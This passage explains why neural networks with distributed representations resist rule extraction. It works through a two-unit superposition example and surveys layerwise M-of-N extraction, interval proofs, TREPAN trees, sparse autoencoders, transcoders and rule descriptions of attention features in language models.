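If the hidden activations are graded, a hierarchy can pass this check without matching the network, as in the earlier example of unit Z with inputs at 0.8.

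## How a distributed representation defeats the rules

The hidden units that feed Z have graded activations, but each could still stand for one concept. In the distributed representations Thrun had in mind, each unit takes part in several concepts, so a condition such as "h1 is on" may not match any statement about the input. Knowing every weight exactly doesn't solve the problem, as a layer with only two units can show.

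### Three features in two units

A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space, which has one axis for each unit. Suppose a layer has two units, u1 and u2, and has to represent three features, A, B and C. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). The units have no activation function, so their activations are just weighted sums:

u1 = A − 0.5B − 0.5C

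u2 = 0.87B − 0.87C

Feature A alone gives the activations (1, 0), B alone gives (−0.5, 0.87) and C alone gives (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer has a threshold unit to detect each feature. It projects the activations onto that feature's direction, which means multiplying them by the direction's coordinates and adding the results:

- detector A is on if u1 exceeds 0.25
- detector B is on if −0.5u1 + 0.87u2 exceeds 0.25
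- detector C is on if −0.5u1 − 0.87u2 exceeds 0.25

| Features present | u1 | u2 | Sum at detector A | Sum at detector B | Sum at detector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
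| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first seven rows, where at most two features are present, each detector's sum is at least 0.5 if its feature is present and at most 0 if it is absent, so all three detectors are correct. When all three features are present, they cancel out, and the layer is in the same state as when none are present.

Compiling the detectors into rules gives much worse results. If each unit counts as +1 when its activation is above 0 and as −1 otherwise, the detectors' weights lead to three rules:

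- if u1, then A
- if u2, then B
- if not u2, then C

These rules follow correctly from the weights, but they are wrong in three of the seven cases. They output C when no feature is present, add C when only A is present, and omit B when B and C are present together.

Moving the cuts can't fix this. With one cut per unit, the two units have only four possible codes, from low-low to high-high. Rules must give the same answer to every case with the same code, so no set of rules, however long, can get more than four of the seven cases right.

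As in the four-point example, a second cut helps. Cuts at −0.25 and 0.25 on both units give nine codes, and each of the seven cases has a different one. The rule for B is then "if u2 is high, or if u1 is low and u2 is in the middle". This rule is correct, but its conditions are hard to interpret, because u2 is in the middle when no feature is present, when only A is present, and when B and C are both present.

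### The same function with different units

The meaning of a unit can also be arbitrary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained this for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words, and the same argument applies to any layer without an activation function. Write the layer's activations as Wx, where x is the input and W the matrix of weights, and write the sums in the next layer as VWx. For any invertible matrix M, one can replace W with MW and V with VM⁻¹, and the sums stay the same:

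(VM⁻¹)(MW)x = VWx

For example, replace u1 and u2 with v1 = u1 + u2 and v2 = u1 − u2. Detector A's condition becomes "0.5v1 + 0.5v2 exceeds 0.25", and detector B's becomes "0.18v1 − 0.68v2 exceeds 0.25". The network gives the same answers on every input, but detector A, which used to depend on u1 alone, now depends on both v1 and v2.

We therefore can't work out from the relation between inputs and outputs what a unit in a linear layer means, or even how many connections its detectors need. Ordinary training doesn't clearly favour one set of axes either, even with weight decay, because rotating them doesn't change the penalty.

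#### What activation functions change

An activation function that acts on each unit separately removes most of this freedom. Suppose u1 is 1 and u2 is −1. A ReLU would change them to 1 and 0. The mixed sums v1 and v2 are 0 and 2, which a ReLU would leave unchanged. Undoing the mixing then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the two networks are no longer equivalent.

Some changes that don't mix units are still harmless. In a ReLU layer, one can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's activation by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In a layer that uses tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, one can reorder units or reverse their signs.

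Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, but they add that an activation function only encourages features to line up with units. This effect can be weak, because a ReLU layer is linear while all its units stay on, and tanh is almost linear for small sums (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997). A layer can also have more features than units, so they can't each have their own unit.

### Testing rules layer by layer

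Critics of unit-by-unit rules had argued that the hidden units of a deep network are unlikely to represent anything significant. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested this by searching for M-of-N rules for the units in every layer. For each unit, their program works as follows:

1. Choose a cut for the unit, at the value that reveals the most about which class the network will predict.
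2. Choose a cut for each of its inputs, at the value that reveals the most about whether the unit is above its own cut. Negate the condition if the connection has a negative weight.
3. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights, with the largest first.
4. For every N, take the first N conditions and test the rule "M of N" for every M from 1 to N. Also test the rules "always on" and "always off".
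5. Keep the rule with the lowest value of error + β × complexity.

The error is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree about whether the unit is above its cut. To measure complexity, the program counts the conditions the rule would contain if written out as conjunctive rules. For example, "3 of 6" becomes 20 rules with three conditions each, or 60 conditions in total. The complexity is the logarithm of this number divided by the logarithm of the largest number possible for a unit with that many inputs. It is 0 for a single condition and 1 for the longest possible M-of-N rule.

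The number β sets the price of complexity. In an example from Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, a unit receives a patch of 25 pixels from pictures of clothing. Raising β gave four rules in turn:

| Rule | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 0.227 | 6.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.138 | 7.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.099 | 10.0% |
| 1 of 1 | 0 | 33.0% |

#### A heuristic search

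Sorting by weight makes the search fast. A unit with 128 inputs has 2¹²⁸ sets of conditions, but the program tests only 8,258 rules. Odense proved that this search finds the most accurate M-of-N rule if the inputs are binary and all their combinations are equally common. It may miss the best rule if some inputs are correlated. For example, when two inputs with large weights nearly always agree, the second adds little to a rule, and an input with a smaller weight might be more useful.

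Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested the shortcut by comparing their program with CORELS, which finds provably optimal rule lists within limits that the user sets. On small networks, CORELS's rules were between 0.6 and about three percentage points more accurate at similar complexity. On a network for the promoter task, CORELS ran out of memory. Their program's search therefore seems good enough to compare layers, but a poor result doesn't prove that no better rule exists.

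#### Three networks for handwritten digits

The main test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained three networks with the same four layers. The first two layers are convolutional, so each unit receives input from a small patch and many units share the same weights. These layers have 16 and 8 filters, or sets of shared weights. The third is a linear layer with 128 units, and the fourth is a softmax layer, which has one output unit per digit and turns the output units' sums into probabilities.

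One network used ReLUs in its convolutional layers and another used tanh. The third also used ReLUs, but its first three layers were trained as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without labels. In that network, only the softmax layer learned to recognise digits.

The program gave each layer's rules the network's true activations from the layer below, so errors could not build up from one layer to the next. It also chose cuts separately for each unit's inputs, so the same hidden unit could have different cuts in different rules, and the rules do not join into a hierarchy.

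#### Errors that longer rules can't remove

With β set to 0, the program picks the most accurate rule it can find regardless of length. In the inner layers, even these rules made errors. Odense and d'Avila Garcez wrote that there were "hard limitations" that no amount of complexity could overcome.

The two-unit layer has this kind of error floor. With one cut per unit, rules of any length get at least three of the seven cases wrong, and a second cut removes all the errors. Odense also named the single cut as a limitation and expected more levels to make the rules more accurate but longer. The floor in the digit networks therefore depends on the kind of rule and the search, as well as on what training did to the units.

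The ReLU and tanh networks had similar floors, but the tanh network's rules could be made much shorter before their accuracy fell noticeably. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspected that this is because tanh flattens out near −1 and 1, which could leave fewer inputs that matter only slightly. The linear layer offers some support for this, because it has no activation function in either network, yet its rules were also simpler in the tanh network, where its inputs come from tanh units.

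In both networks, the linear layer was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez attributed this to its large number of inputs, many of which are individually too weak to include in a rule but together change the result, like the weak connections to unit Z. The freedom to mix linear units may also contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation because the best rules in the experiment use the same 128 linear units as their conditions.

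#### A readable last layer

Those rules describe the softmax layer. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested this layer again in networks that recognise faces and items of clothing, and found short, accurate rules each time.

| Dataset | Fidelity with no penalty | Complexity | Fidelity with β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
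| Clothing | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

For the digits, the network's most faithful rules were only 0.9 percentage points better than rules a person could read, but they were far longer. With 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.06 corresponds to a rule such as "3 of 9", while a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to a rule with more than 10²⁷ conditions when written out in full.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because each output unit is usually off. If the ten digits are equally common, a rule that always predicts "off" for a given digit is right 90% of the time. For the faces, which belong to 40 people, such a rule would be right 97.5% of the time. The extracted rules still avoid most of the errors that always predicting "off" would make. But their conditions are hidden units that have no accurate rules of their own, so the rules explain only the last step of a decision.

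Extracted rules can also disagree with the network on unusual inputs. In a preliminary test, Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images of digits so that the network misclassified every one. The most complex softmax rules classified 376 of them correctly. This may help resist such attacks, but it also means the rules disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of the altered images, despite a fidelity of over 99% on ordinary ones.

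#### The autoencoder

The autoencoder showed the opposite pattern. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe than those of the other two networks. At medium complexity, for instance, its rules had an error of 6.1%, compared with 6.6% for slightly more complex rules from the tanh network. Fairly simple rules also described its linear layer without much loss, but the program found no accurate rules of any length for its softmax layer.

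Odense and d'Avila Garcez left the reason open. A plausible reason is that the other networks could adapt their linear units to the softmax layer during training, whereas the autoencoder's units had learned only to reproduce images. Many units may then each carry a little of the information about a digit. If so, the same architecture can have a readable or unreadable last layer, depending on its training.

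The evidence indicates that these networks probably have no accurate hierarchy of M-of-N rules with one cut per unit. Odense concluded more broadly that they have no accurate hierarchy of rules, since a hierarchy would be no better than the rules for its worst layer. Extending the finding to other rules would require a test with more levels and a more thorough search.

### More features than units

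Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer's dimensions are the independent directions in its activation space, so a layer of n units has at most n dimensions. The layer with u1 and u2 is an example, because it represents three features in two dimensions.

By 2022, neuroscientists had long studied population codes, in which groups of cells represent something together, and researchers had speculated about superposition in neural networks. That year, Elhage and colleagues set out to demonstrate superposition in very small networks whose features they had chosen.

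One of these networks was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with ReLUs. When the features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as directions pointing roughly to the corners of a pentagon.

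Rare features make superposition worthwhile because they seldom interfere with one another. The layer with u1 and u2 fails only when A, B and C are all present. If the features occur independently, that happens in one of every eight inputs when each feature is present half the time, but in only one of every 8,000 when each is present 5% of the time. Larger layers have room for many more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

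Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. They also had trouble defining a feature. They preferred to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, but admitted that this was slightly circular. The choice of definition matters for rule extraction because a unit that seems to mix several features under one definition might represent a single feature under another.

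#### Weights that come from crowding

Superposition affects the weights as well as the activations. Substituting the formula for u1 into detector A's condition gives

A − 0.5B − 0.5C > 0.25

The exact rules for detector A are therefore "if A and not B" and "if A and not C", although the task was only to report A. The conditions on B and C are there because three features share two dimensions, so even someone who found the right features and compiled the weights exactly would get rules with unnecessary conditions.

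Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. Their note is informal, and they asked readers to treat its results with low confidence. In one test, they trained two small networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, on the same task from different random starting points. The weights that the task required were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

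Interference weights can't always be pruned by size. In a more complicated network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, their sizes overlapped with those of the useful weights, so removing weights below a certain size would keep some of the interference and delete part of what the network had learned. Removing all the interference isn't clearly right either, because those weights affect the network's answers, and rules without them would be less faithful to the network.

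### Single units in language models

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought that units in large language models rarely matched clean features. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A separate program can find directions in a layer's activations, called learned features. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that many of these features have a much more consistent meaning than individual units.

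The review also warns that polysemantic units don't prove superposition. A linear layer with two features and two units could give each feature its own unit, but if the units are instead the sum and the difference of the features, each one responds to both. Whether the cause is superposition or this kind of mixing, a rule with a polysemantic unit as a condition would be hard to interpret.

#### Evidence that a few units can be enough

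The strongest evidence in favour of single units comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, a research organisation. They looked for the units that Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, needs to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the most important ones and held all the others at their average activations.

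About 200 units were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and without them it almost disappeared. The circuit was about as small as one made from learned features, but only with a better method of estimating each unit's contribution. With an older method, the circuits of single units were somewhat larger.

A transformer contains blocks of ordinary units, called MLPs, whose activations pass through another set of weights before leaving the block. Circuits made from these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the block's outputs, and Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in two Gemma 2 models. They suggested that the activation function gives the units a privileged basis, while the outputs are linear mixtures. This explanation fits the change-of-basis argument well.

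They then tested a version of Llama on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, their program found 257 important units. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

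Changing the activation of one unit in the group for naming capitals switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions. This is good evidence that a single unit in a language model can have a consistent role, at least on questions of this type.

#### Why this is not yet a set of rules

A small circuit shows that few units matter for a task, but a polysemantic unit could belong to small circuits for several tasks. "This unit is on" would then mean one thing in a question about capitals and something else in another text. The agreement test also used sentences from four simple templates, so it didn't cover most of what the model can do.

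Even within one task, the units have many connections. When Arora and colleagues ranked the connections among the 1,000 most important units, they needed about 100,000 connections, or roughly 100 per unit, to keep just over 80% of the preference for the right verb. The activations are also graded, and the experiment on capitals worked by multiplying them by different amounts. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

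Sparse connections may make units more meaningful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues reported that their circuits often contained units that match natural concepts, and that some channels of the residual stream matched them too. The residual stream is the running total to which each block of a transformer adds its output. It has no activation function, so in an ordinary transformer its channels could be arbitrary mixtures. Limiting the number of nonzero weights restricts such mixing, because mixing usually adds connections, as it did for detector A.

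### Signs of a distributed layer

Before compiling a network, people can look for several signs that a layer's concepts don't match its units. Each sign has other possible causes.

Graded activations are the easiest to check for. In the two-unit layer, u1 takes five values and u2 takes three, so histograms of their activations would have more than two peaks. But a graded unit may simply represent a quantity, such as brightness, and binary rules will then still fail even though the unit has a clear meaning.

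Another sign is a large number of weakly relevant inputs. One can check for this by adding conditions to a unit's rule in order of weight and plotting the error. If a few inputs control the unit, the error should fall quickly and then level off. If it keeps falling slowly through dozens of conditions, a short rule probably won't describe the unit well.

An error floor appears when the rules still fail to match the unit even with no limit on their length. Too few cuts or a poor search can also cause a floor, so more levels and a different search are worth trying before attributing it to the representation. The layer above should be tested separately, because in the ReLU and tanh networks for digits, the hardest layer to describe came just before the easiest.

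Finally, the rules may change between training runs. To check this, one can train the network again from different random weights, match units that have similar activations on the same inputs, and compare their rules. Conditions that appear in only one run may come from interference, and a unit with no counterpart may be an arbitrary mixture. Different rules can also be harmless, because some functions, like the earlier one of x, y and z, have two equally short sets of rules. Two networks could learn such a function perfectly and still give different rules.

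## What can be done with a network that cannot be compiled unit by unit

If rules cannot accurately describe a network's individual units, there are two other ways to look for rules. One is to ignore what the units mean and look for rules that map inputs directly to outputs. The other is to rewrite each layer as a long list of features, few of which are active at once, and look for rules that connect those features.

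### Proving rules with intervals

Thrun chose the first way. His method, validity-interval analysis, tries to prove that a proposed rule holds for every input it covers. It assumes that the rule is wrong and looks for a contradiction:

1. Give each unit an interval within which its activation must lie. The rule's conditions supply the intervals for the inputs, and the hidden units start with the full range from 0 to 1.
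2. Give the output unit an interval that contradicts the rule. If the rule predicts an output above 0.5, for example, this interval runs from 0 to 0.5.
3. Work forwards. For each unit, find the smallest and largest weighted sums that the intervals in the layer below allow, and narrow the unit's interval to match.
4. Work backwards. For each unit in the layer below, find the smallest and largest activations that are compatible with the intervals above, and narrow its interval too.
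5. Repeat this for all the layers. If an interval becomes empty, no input can break the rule, so the rule is true. If the intervals stop shrinking before that, the method has proved nothing.

Steps 3 and 4 use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when other weighted sums have fixed limits. The logistic activation function isn't linear, but it always rises, so the method can convert any limit on a unit's activation into a limit on its weighted sum.

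#### A proof for the exclusive-or network

In this example, the exclusive-or network has logistic units, all its weights and thresholds are multiplied by ten, and its inputs can have any value between 0 and 1. The proposed rule is "if x1 is at least 0.55 and x2 is at most 0.45, then y", where y counts as true above 0.5. The proof starts by assuming that y is at most 0.5.

Working forwards, we find that x1 + x2 lies between 0.55 and 1.45. This puts h1 between 0.62 and 1.00, and h2 between 0.00 and 0.38. The difference h1 − h2 could therefore be as low as 0.24, which would make y about 0.07. This does not yet contradict the assumption.

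Working backwards, y can be at most 0.5 only if h1 − h2 is at most 0.5. Since h2 is at most 0.38, h1 must be at most 0.88, and since h1 is at least 0.62, h2 must be at least 0.12. In the layer below, the limit on h1 requires x1 + x2 to be at most 0.70, while the limit on h2 requires the same sum to be at least 1.30. No inputs satisfy both limits, which proves the rule.

The proof covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't require binary hidden units. Within the rule's range, h1 can be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.00.

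#### Finding rules to prove

The method only checks rules, so the candidate rules have to come from elsewhere. In his experiments, Thrun started with a rule covering a single input, which is trivially correct, and widened its intervals a little at a time as long as the proof succeeded. He also described the opposite search, which starts with the rule "every input belongs to this class" and splits it into smaller rules whenever the proof fails. A third option is to train a decision tree on the same data and check its rules against the network.

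#### The robot arm

Thrun's main test used a network he had trained on 8,192 examples to locate the tip of a robot arm. The arm stood on a table, and some settings of its joints would have driven the tip into the table. The rules had to separate these unsafe settings from the safe ones. Whenever a random setting fell outside all the existing rules, the program started a new rule from that setting.

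| Rules extracted | Share of all joint settings covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun also wrote that, on average, about 11 rules covered more than half of the settings. This conflicts with the figure of 47.8% for 100 rules, and he didn't explain the difference. Either way, the first rules covered a lot of the settings and later rules added very little.

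One of the most general rules was "if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°, then safe". This rule alone covers 17.1% of all settings. The program started with an upper and a lower limit for each of the five joints and removed eight of those ten limits.

Rules that started near the table were much narrower. The boundary between safe and unsafe settings is curved, and each rule covers a box with straight sides, so no finite number of rules can fill the space completely. The rules match the network on every setting they cover and do not apply to the remaining 15.6%, so this gap reduces their coverage but not their fidelity.

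#### What the method can't prove

Each proof requires many rounds of linear programming, though Thrun found that the intervals settled reasonably fast, including in larger networks. He warned that searching for rules could take a very long time without some knowledge of the problem to guide it.

A more basic limitation is that the method analyses each layer of weights separately, so it can miss rules that are true. Suppose three inputs between 0 and 1 feed three steep hidden units:

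- h1 is on if x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.5
- h2 is on if x2 exceeds x3 by more than 0.5
- h3 is on if x3 exceeds x1 by more than 0.5

No two of these units can be on together, because that would require two inputs to differ by more than 1. An output unit that needs at least two of them is therefore always off. But each hidden unit can be on or off by itself, so its interval stays at nearly 0 to 1. If we look only at the next layer, any two of them could be on. No interval shrinks, so the method can't prove that the output is always off.

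Analysing several layers together would catch such cases, but exact checking is very slow in the worst case. Thrun warned that faster approximate methods might accept false rules, and he doubted that accurate, compact rules exist for every network.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave up proof to get shorter descriptions. Their program, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box and grows a decision tree that imitates it:

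1. Label the training examples with the network's answers.
2. Choose the branch where another test could improve fidelity most. This is the branch with the largest product of two numbers: the share of inputs that reach it, and the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Generate more inputs that would reach this branch and run them through the network, until there are at least 1,000 examples to work with.
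4. Find the single condition that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by building an M-of-N test around it, one condition at a time.
5. Stop splitting a branch when nearly all its inputs seem to belong to one class, and stop growing the tree when it has 15 tests.

The third step solves a common problem with decision trees. Each test divides the examples, so an ordinary tree has to choose its lowest tests based on very few examples. TREPAN can generate more examples as needed because the network labels them.

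TREPAN stops extending a branch once its queries to the network show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the branch's inputs belong to the same class. If every query gives the same answer, 59 are enough. Up to one input in 20 may still be an exception, and a rule with any exceptions would fail Thrun's test. The 95% share also refers to inputs that TREPAN generates, which can include combinations that never occur in real data because it draws each attribute's value separately.

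The table gives results on examples that were not used to train the networks or the trees. Because each task has two classes, the share of mistakes reproduced can be calculated from the two accuracies and the fidelity.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Fidelity | Network's mistakes reproduced | Tests in tree: TREPAN, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% | 11.8, 17.5 |
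| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% | 9.2, 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% | 10.0, 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% | 11.2, 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also reproduced far more of the network's mistakes than Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules had. On the two DNA tasks, however, someone using the tree to study the network's mistakes would still miss about half of them.

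Craven and Shavlik pointed out that Thrun had shown how to verify an M-of-N rule but not how to search for a concise set of rules. TREPAN could propose rules and Thrun's interval analysis could try to prove each one, so the user would know which parts of the tree are proven and which are only well tested.

### What rules for the whole network leave out

Neither method explains how the network reaches its answers. The proof for the exclusive-or network used intervals for h1 and h2, but the rule it proved contains only x1, x2 and y.

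A rule that only relates inputs to outputs is of limited help to people who want to change a network or predict what a change will do. It doesn't show whether two decisions depend on the same intermediate step, or which weights to adjust if that step is wrong.

Input rules also suit some kinds of data better than others. A range of joint angles is easy to understand, but a language model's input is a sequence of words, and a condition on one position rarely means much. For language models, researchers have mostly taken the second way and looked for better units.

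### Replacing a layer's units with features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of features. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a common version. If x is the layer's list of activations, the autoencoder calculates

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first line gives the activation of each feature. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0, so at most k features are active at once. The second line adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the layer. Training adjusts both sets of weights to bring x̂ as close as possible to x, without changing the original network.

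The layer with units u1 and u2, which represented features A, B and C in two dimensions, is small enough that we can do this by hand. In this example, the autoencoder has three features with the same directions as the three detectors, and it replaces negative values with 0 instead of using TopK.

| Present in the input | Activations of features A, B, C | Original u1, u2 | Rebuilt u1, u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
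| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.25, 0.43 |
| B and C | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −1, 0 | −0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If "active" means above 0, the rule "if feature A is active, then A" and the equivalent rules for B and C are right whenever at most two features are present. No rules about u1 and u2 could achieve this with one cut per unit. The new list has one entry for each concept, which is what unit-by-unit rules need. The table also shows two defects found in real autoencoders. The activations are sometimes 0.5 instead of 1, and the rebuilt layer doesn't always match the original.

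#### From storing to computing

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains at one point, but a rule should describe how one set of activations leads to another. Transcoders are designed to capture that step. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a transcoder as a network that takes the inputs of an MLP (one of a transformer's blocks of ordinary units) and predicts the block's outputs using a large, sparse set of features. The transcoder therefore stands in for the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, features read from one point in the network also help rebuild the outputs of several later blocks, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

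Having few active features shortens the explanation of a single case. If a layer has 24,000 features and 32 of them are active, at most 32 contribute to any sum in the next layer. But another input may activate a different 32, so a rule that covers all inputs could still need thousands of conditions. Sparse activity is therefore not a full substitute for sparse connections.

### Rules for attention features

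*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent work to the old idea of rule extraction. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly and guessing what they have in common. Friedman and colleagues instead looked for explicit rules in GPT-2 small, an early language model.

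They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier words to the current one. A head gives each earlier word a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. Features of the current word, called query features, and features of the earlier word, called key features, determine the share. An output feature of the head then has the activation

max(0, sum over earlier words of attention share × value score)

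where the value score measures how strongly the features of that earlier word promote the output feature. Three kinds of rules follow from this.

- A skip-gram rule requires one word somewhere before another. One feature in the first layer is active when the text contains "If" and later "then".
- An absence rule requires that something is missing. Another feature is active at "com" in a web address, after "://", unless "twitter" also appears.
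- A counting rule depends on how often a word occurs. A third feature becomes more active when "games" appears several times.

These rules correspond to familiar rules for units. A skip-gram rule is a conjunctive rule with two conditions, an absence rule adds a negated condition, and a counting rule resembles an M-of-N rule. Absence rules arise because attention shares must add up to 1. If a distractor such as "twitter" attracts more attention than the relevant word, the relevant word's share falls below a half. With three copies of the distractor, it falls below a quarter.

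#### Extracting and testing the rules

With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million pairs of query and key features for each output feature. To avoid checking them all, the program takes the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 query features that attend to it most strongly. It ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs by multiplying the two scores or, more effectively, by estimating each pair's influence on a small set of texts. The final description lists alternative pairs and predicts that the output feature is active if any of them is present.

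Friedman and colleagues concluded that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still fitted them less closely. In the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had a distractor, a word that lowers the feature's activation, and the share grew in later layers. When copies of a distractor were added to real texts, each copy lowered the activation further. This is good evidence that absence rules, which require a word to be missing, describe something the network does.

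The test would rarely catch a rule that fires too often. It used equal numbers of texts in which a feature was strongly active and randomly chosen texts in which it was inactive, and random texts seldom look like the active ones, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledged. For example, a rule for web addresses that ignored "twitter" would probably pass.

The way the method builds rules leaves other gaps. Each rule mentions only one feature per word, although attention depends on all of a word's features together. The method also assumes that the same features attract attention and promote the output, which isn't always true. The output features have no formal names, and beyond the first layer the rules' conditions are themselves learned features. Joining the rules into a hierarchy would also require rules for the MLP blocks between the attention layers.

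#### Programs instead of rules

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) pursued a similar aim with short Python programs. They recorded how each attention head distributed its attention over simple stories, then gave a summary to a language model, which wrote a program to predict the same pattern from the text alone. The language model revised each program once after seeing where the program did best and worst. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

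Hayes and colleagues scored each program by how much its attention pattern overlapped with the head's real one. They also tried every program on every head in the same model. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2 and nearly all of those in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the best program was one written for a different head. The average overlap for GPT-2 is uncertain, because it is 69% in their main results but 61% in an appendix. A substantial fraction of heads had an overlap below 60%.

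They then replaced the heads' own attention patterns in the working model with the programs, which few rule extractors have done. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. With programs of the wrong type, replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads raised it by more than 1,000%.

This is weaker evidence that the programs capture what the heads do than it seems, because Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of these attend mainly to the first word and contribute little. In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads in this order did no more damage than replacing them with programs. Replacement did less damage than deletion for the later heads in TinyLlama, and at every level tested in the other two models. The programs also describe only which words a head attends to, not what it does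 with the information from them.

### Conditions that features still don't meet

Features partly solve Thrun's problem, because one feature is more likely than one unit to represent a single concept. But features don't necessarily have the binary activations and sparse connections that the old methods relied on, and describing a network through features introduces additional error.

#### Sparse but not binary

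A feature is at 0 most of the time, but when it is active its value can be small or large. Quirke and colleagues found that one feature in a small language model responded to comments in Python code when it was strongly active, but to all sorts of other text when it was weakly active, so whether the feature is active would be a poor condition for a rule.

They tried to remove the problem by training autoencoders and transcoders whose features could only be 0 or 1. On average, the features became easier to interpret. But the rebuilt activations were less accurate, and the language model predicted text less well when they replaced the original activations. Some features with no clear meaning also became active very often, the most frequent on more than half of all words and word fragments. No ordinary feature in the comparison was active on more than 10%.

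When Quirke and colleagues gave frequent features more weight, binary features were no easier to interpret than ordinary ones in the smaller of their two models. Binary features were still easier to interpret in the larger model, but that result comes from a single training run. The researchers suspected that information once held in weak activations had moved into the frequent features, and they didn't recommend binary features for most purposes.

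A simpler way to get nearly binary activations is to treat only a layer's strongest activations as "on". *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this with ordinary units, keeping roughly the 50 strongest. At their highest activations, the units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but across their full range they were clearly harder to interpret. A cutoff near the top therefore gives rule conditions that are easier to interpret, but leaves the weaker activations unexplained.

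#### The error left by reconstruction

Rebuilding a layer imperfectly can change the network's answers. In the hand-built example, when A and B are both present, the sum at each of their detectors falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which is no longer above the threshold, so both detectors switch off. Rules about the features would then describe a network that behaves differently from the original.

A smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a replacement layer better preserves the model's predictions, either. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a layer that kept only its most active units, followed by a trained linear correction. The transcoders reconstructed the layer's outputs more accurately, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original when it used the selected units. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without affecting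 what the model does.

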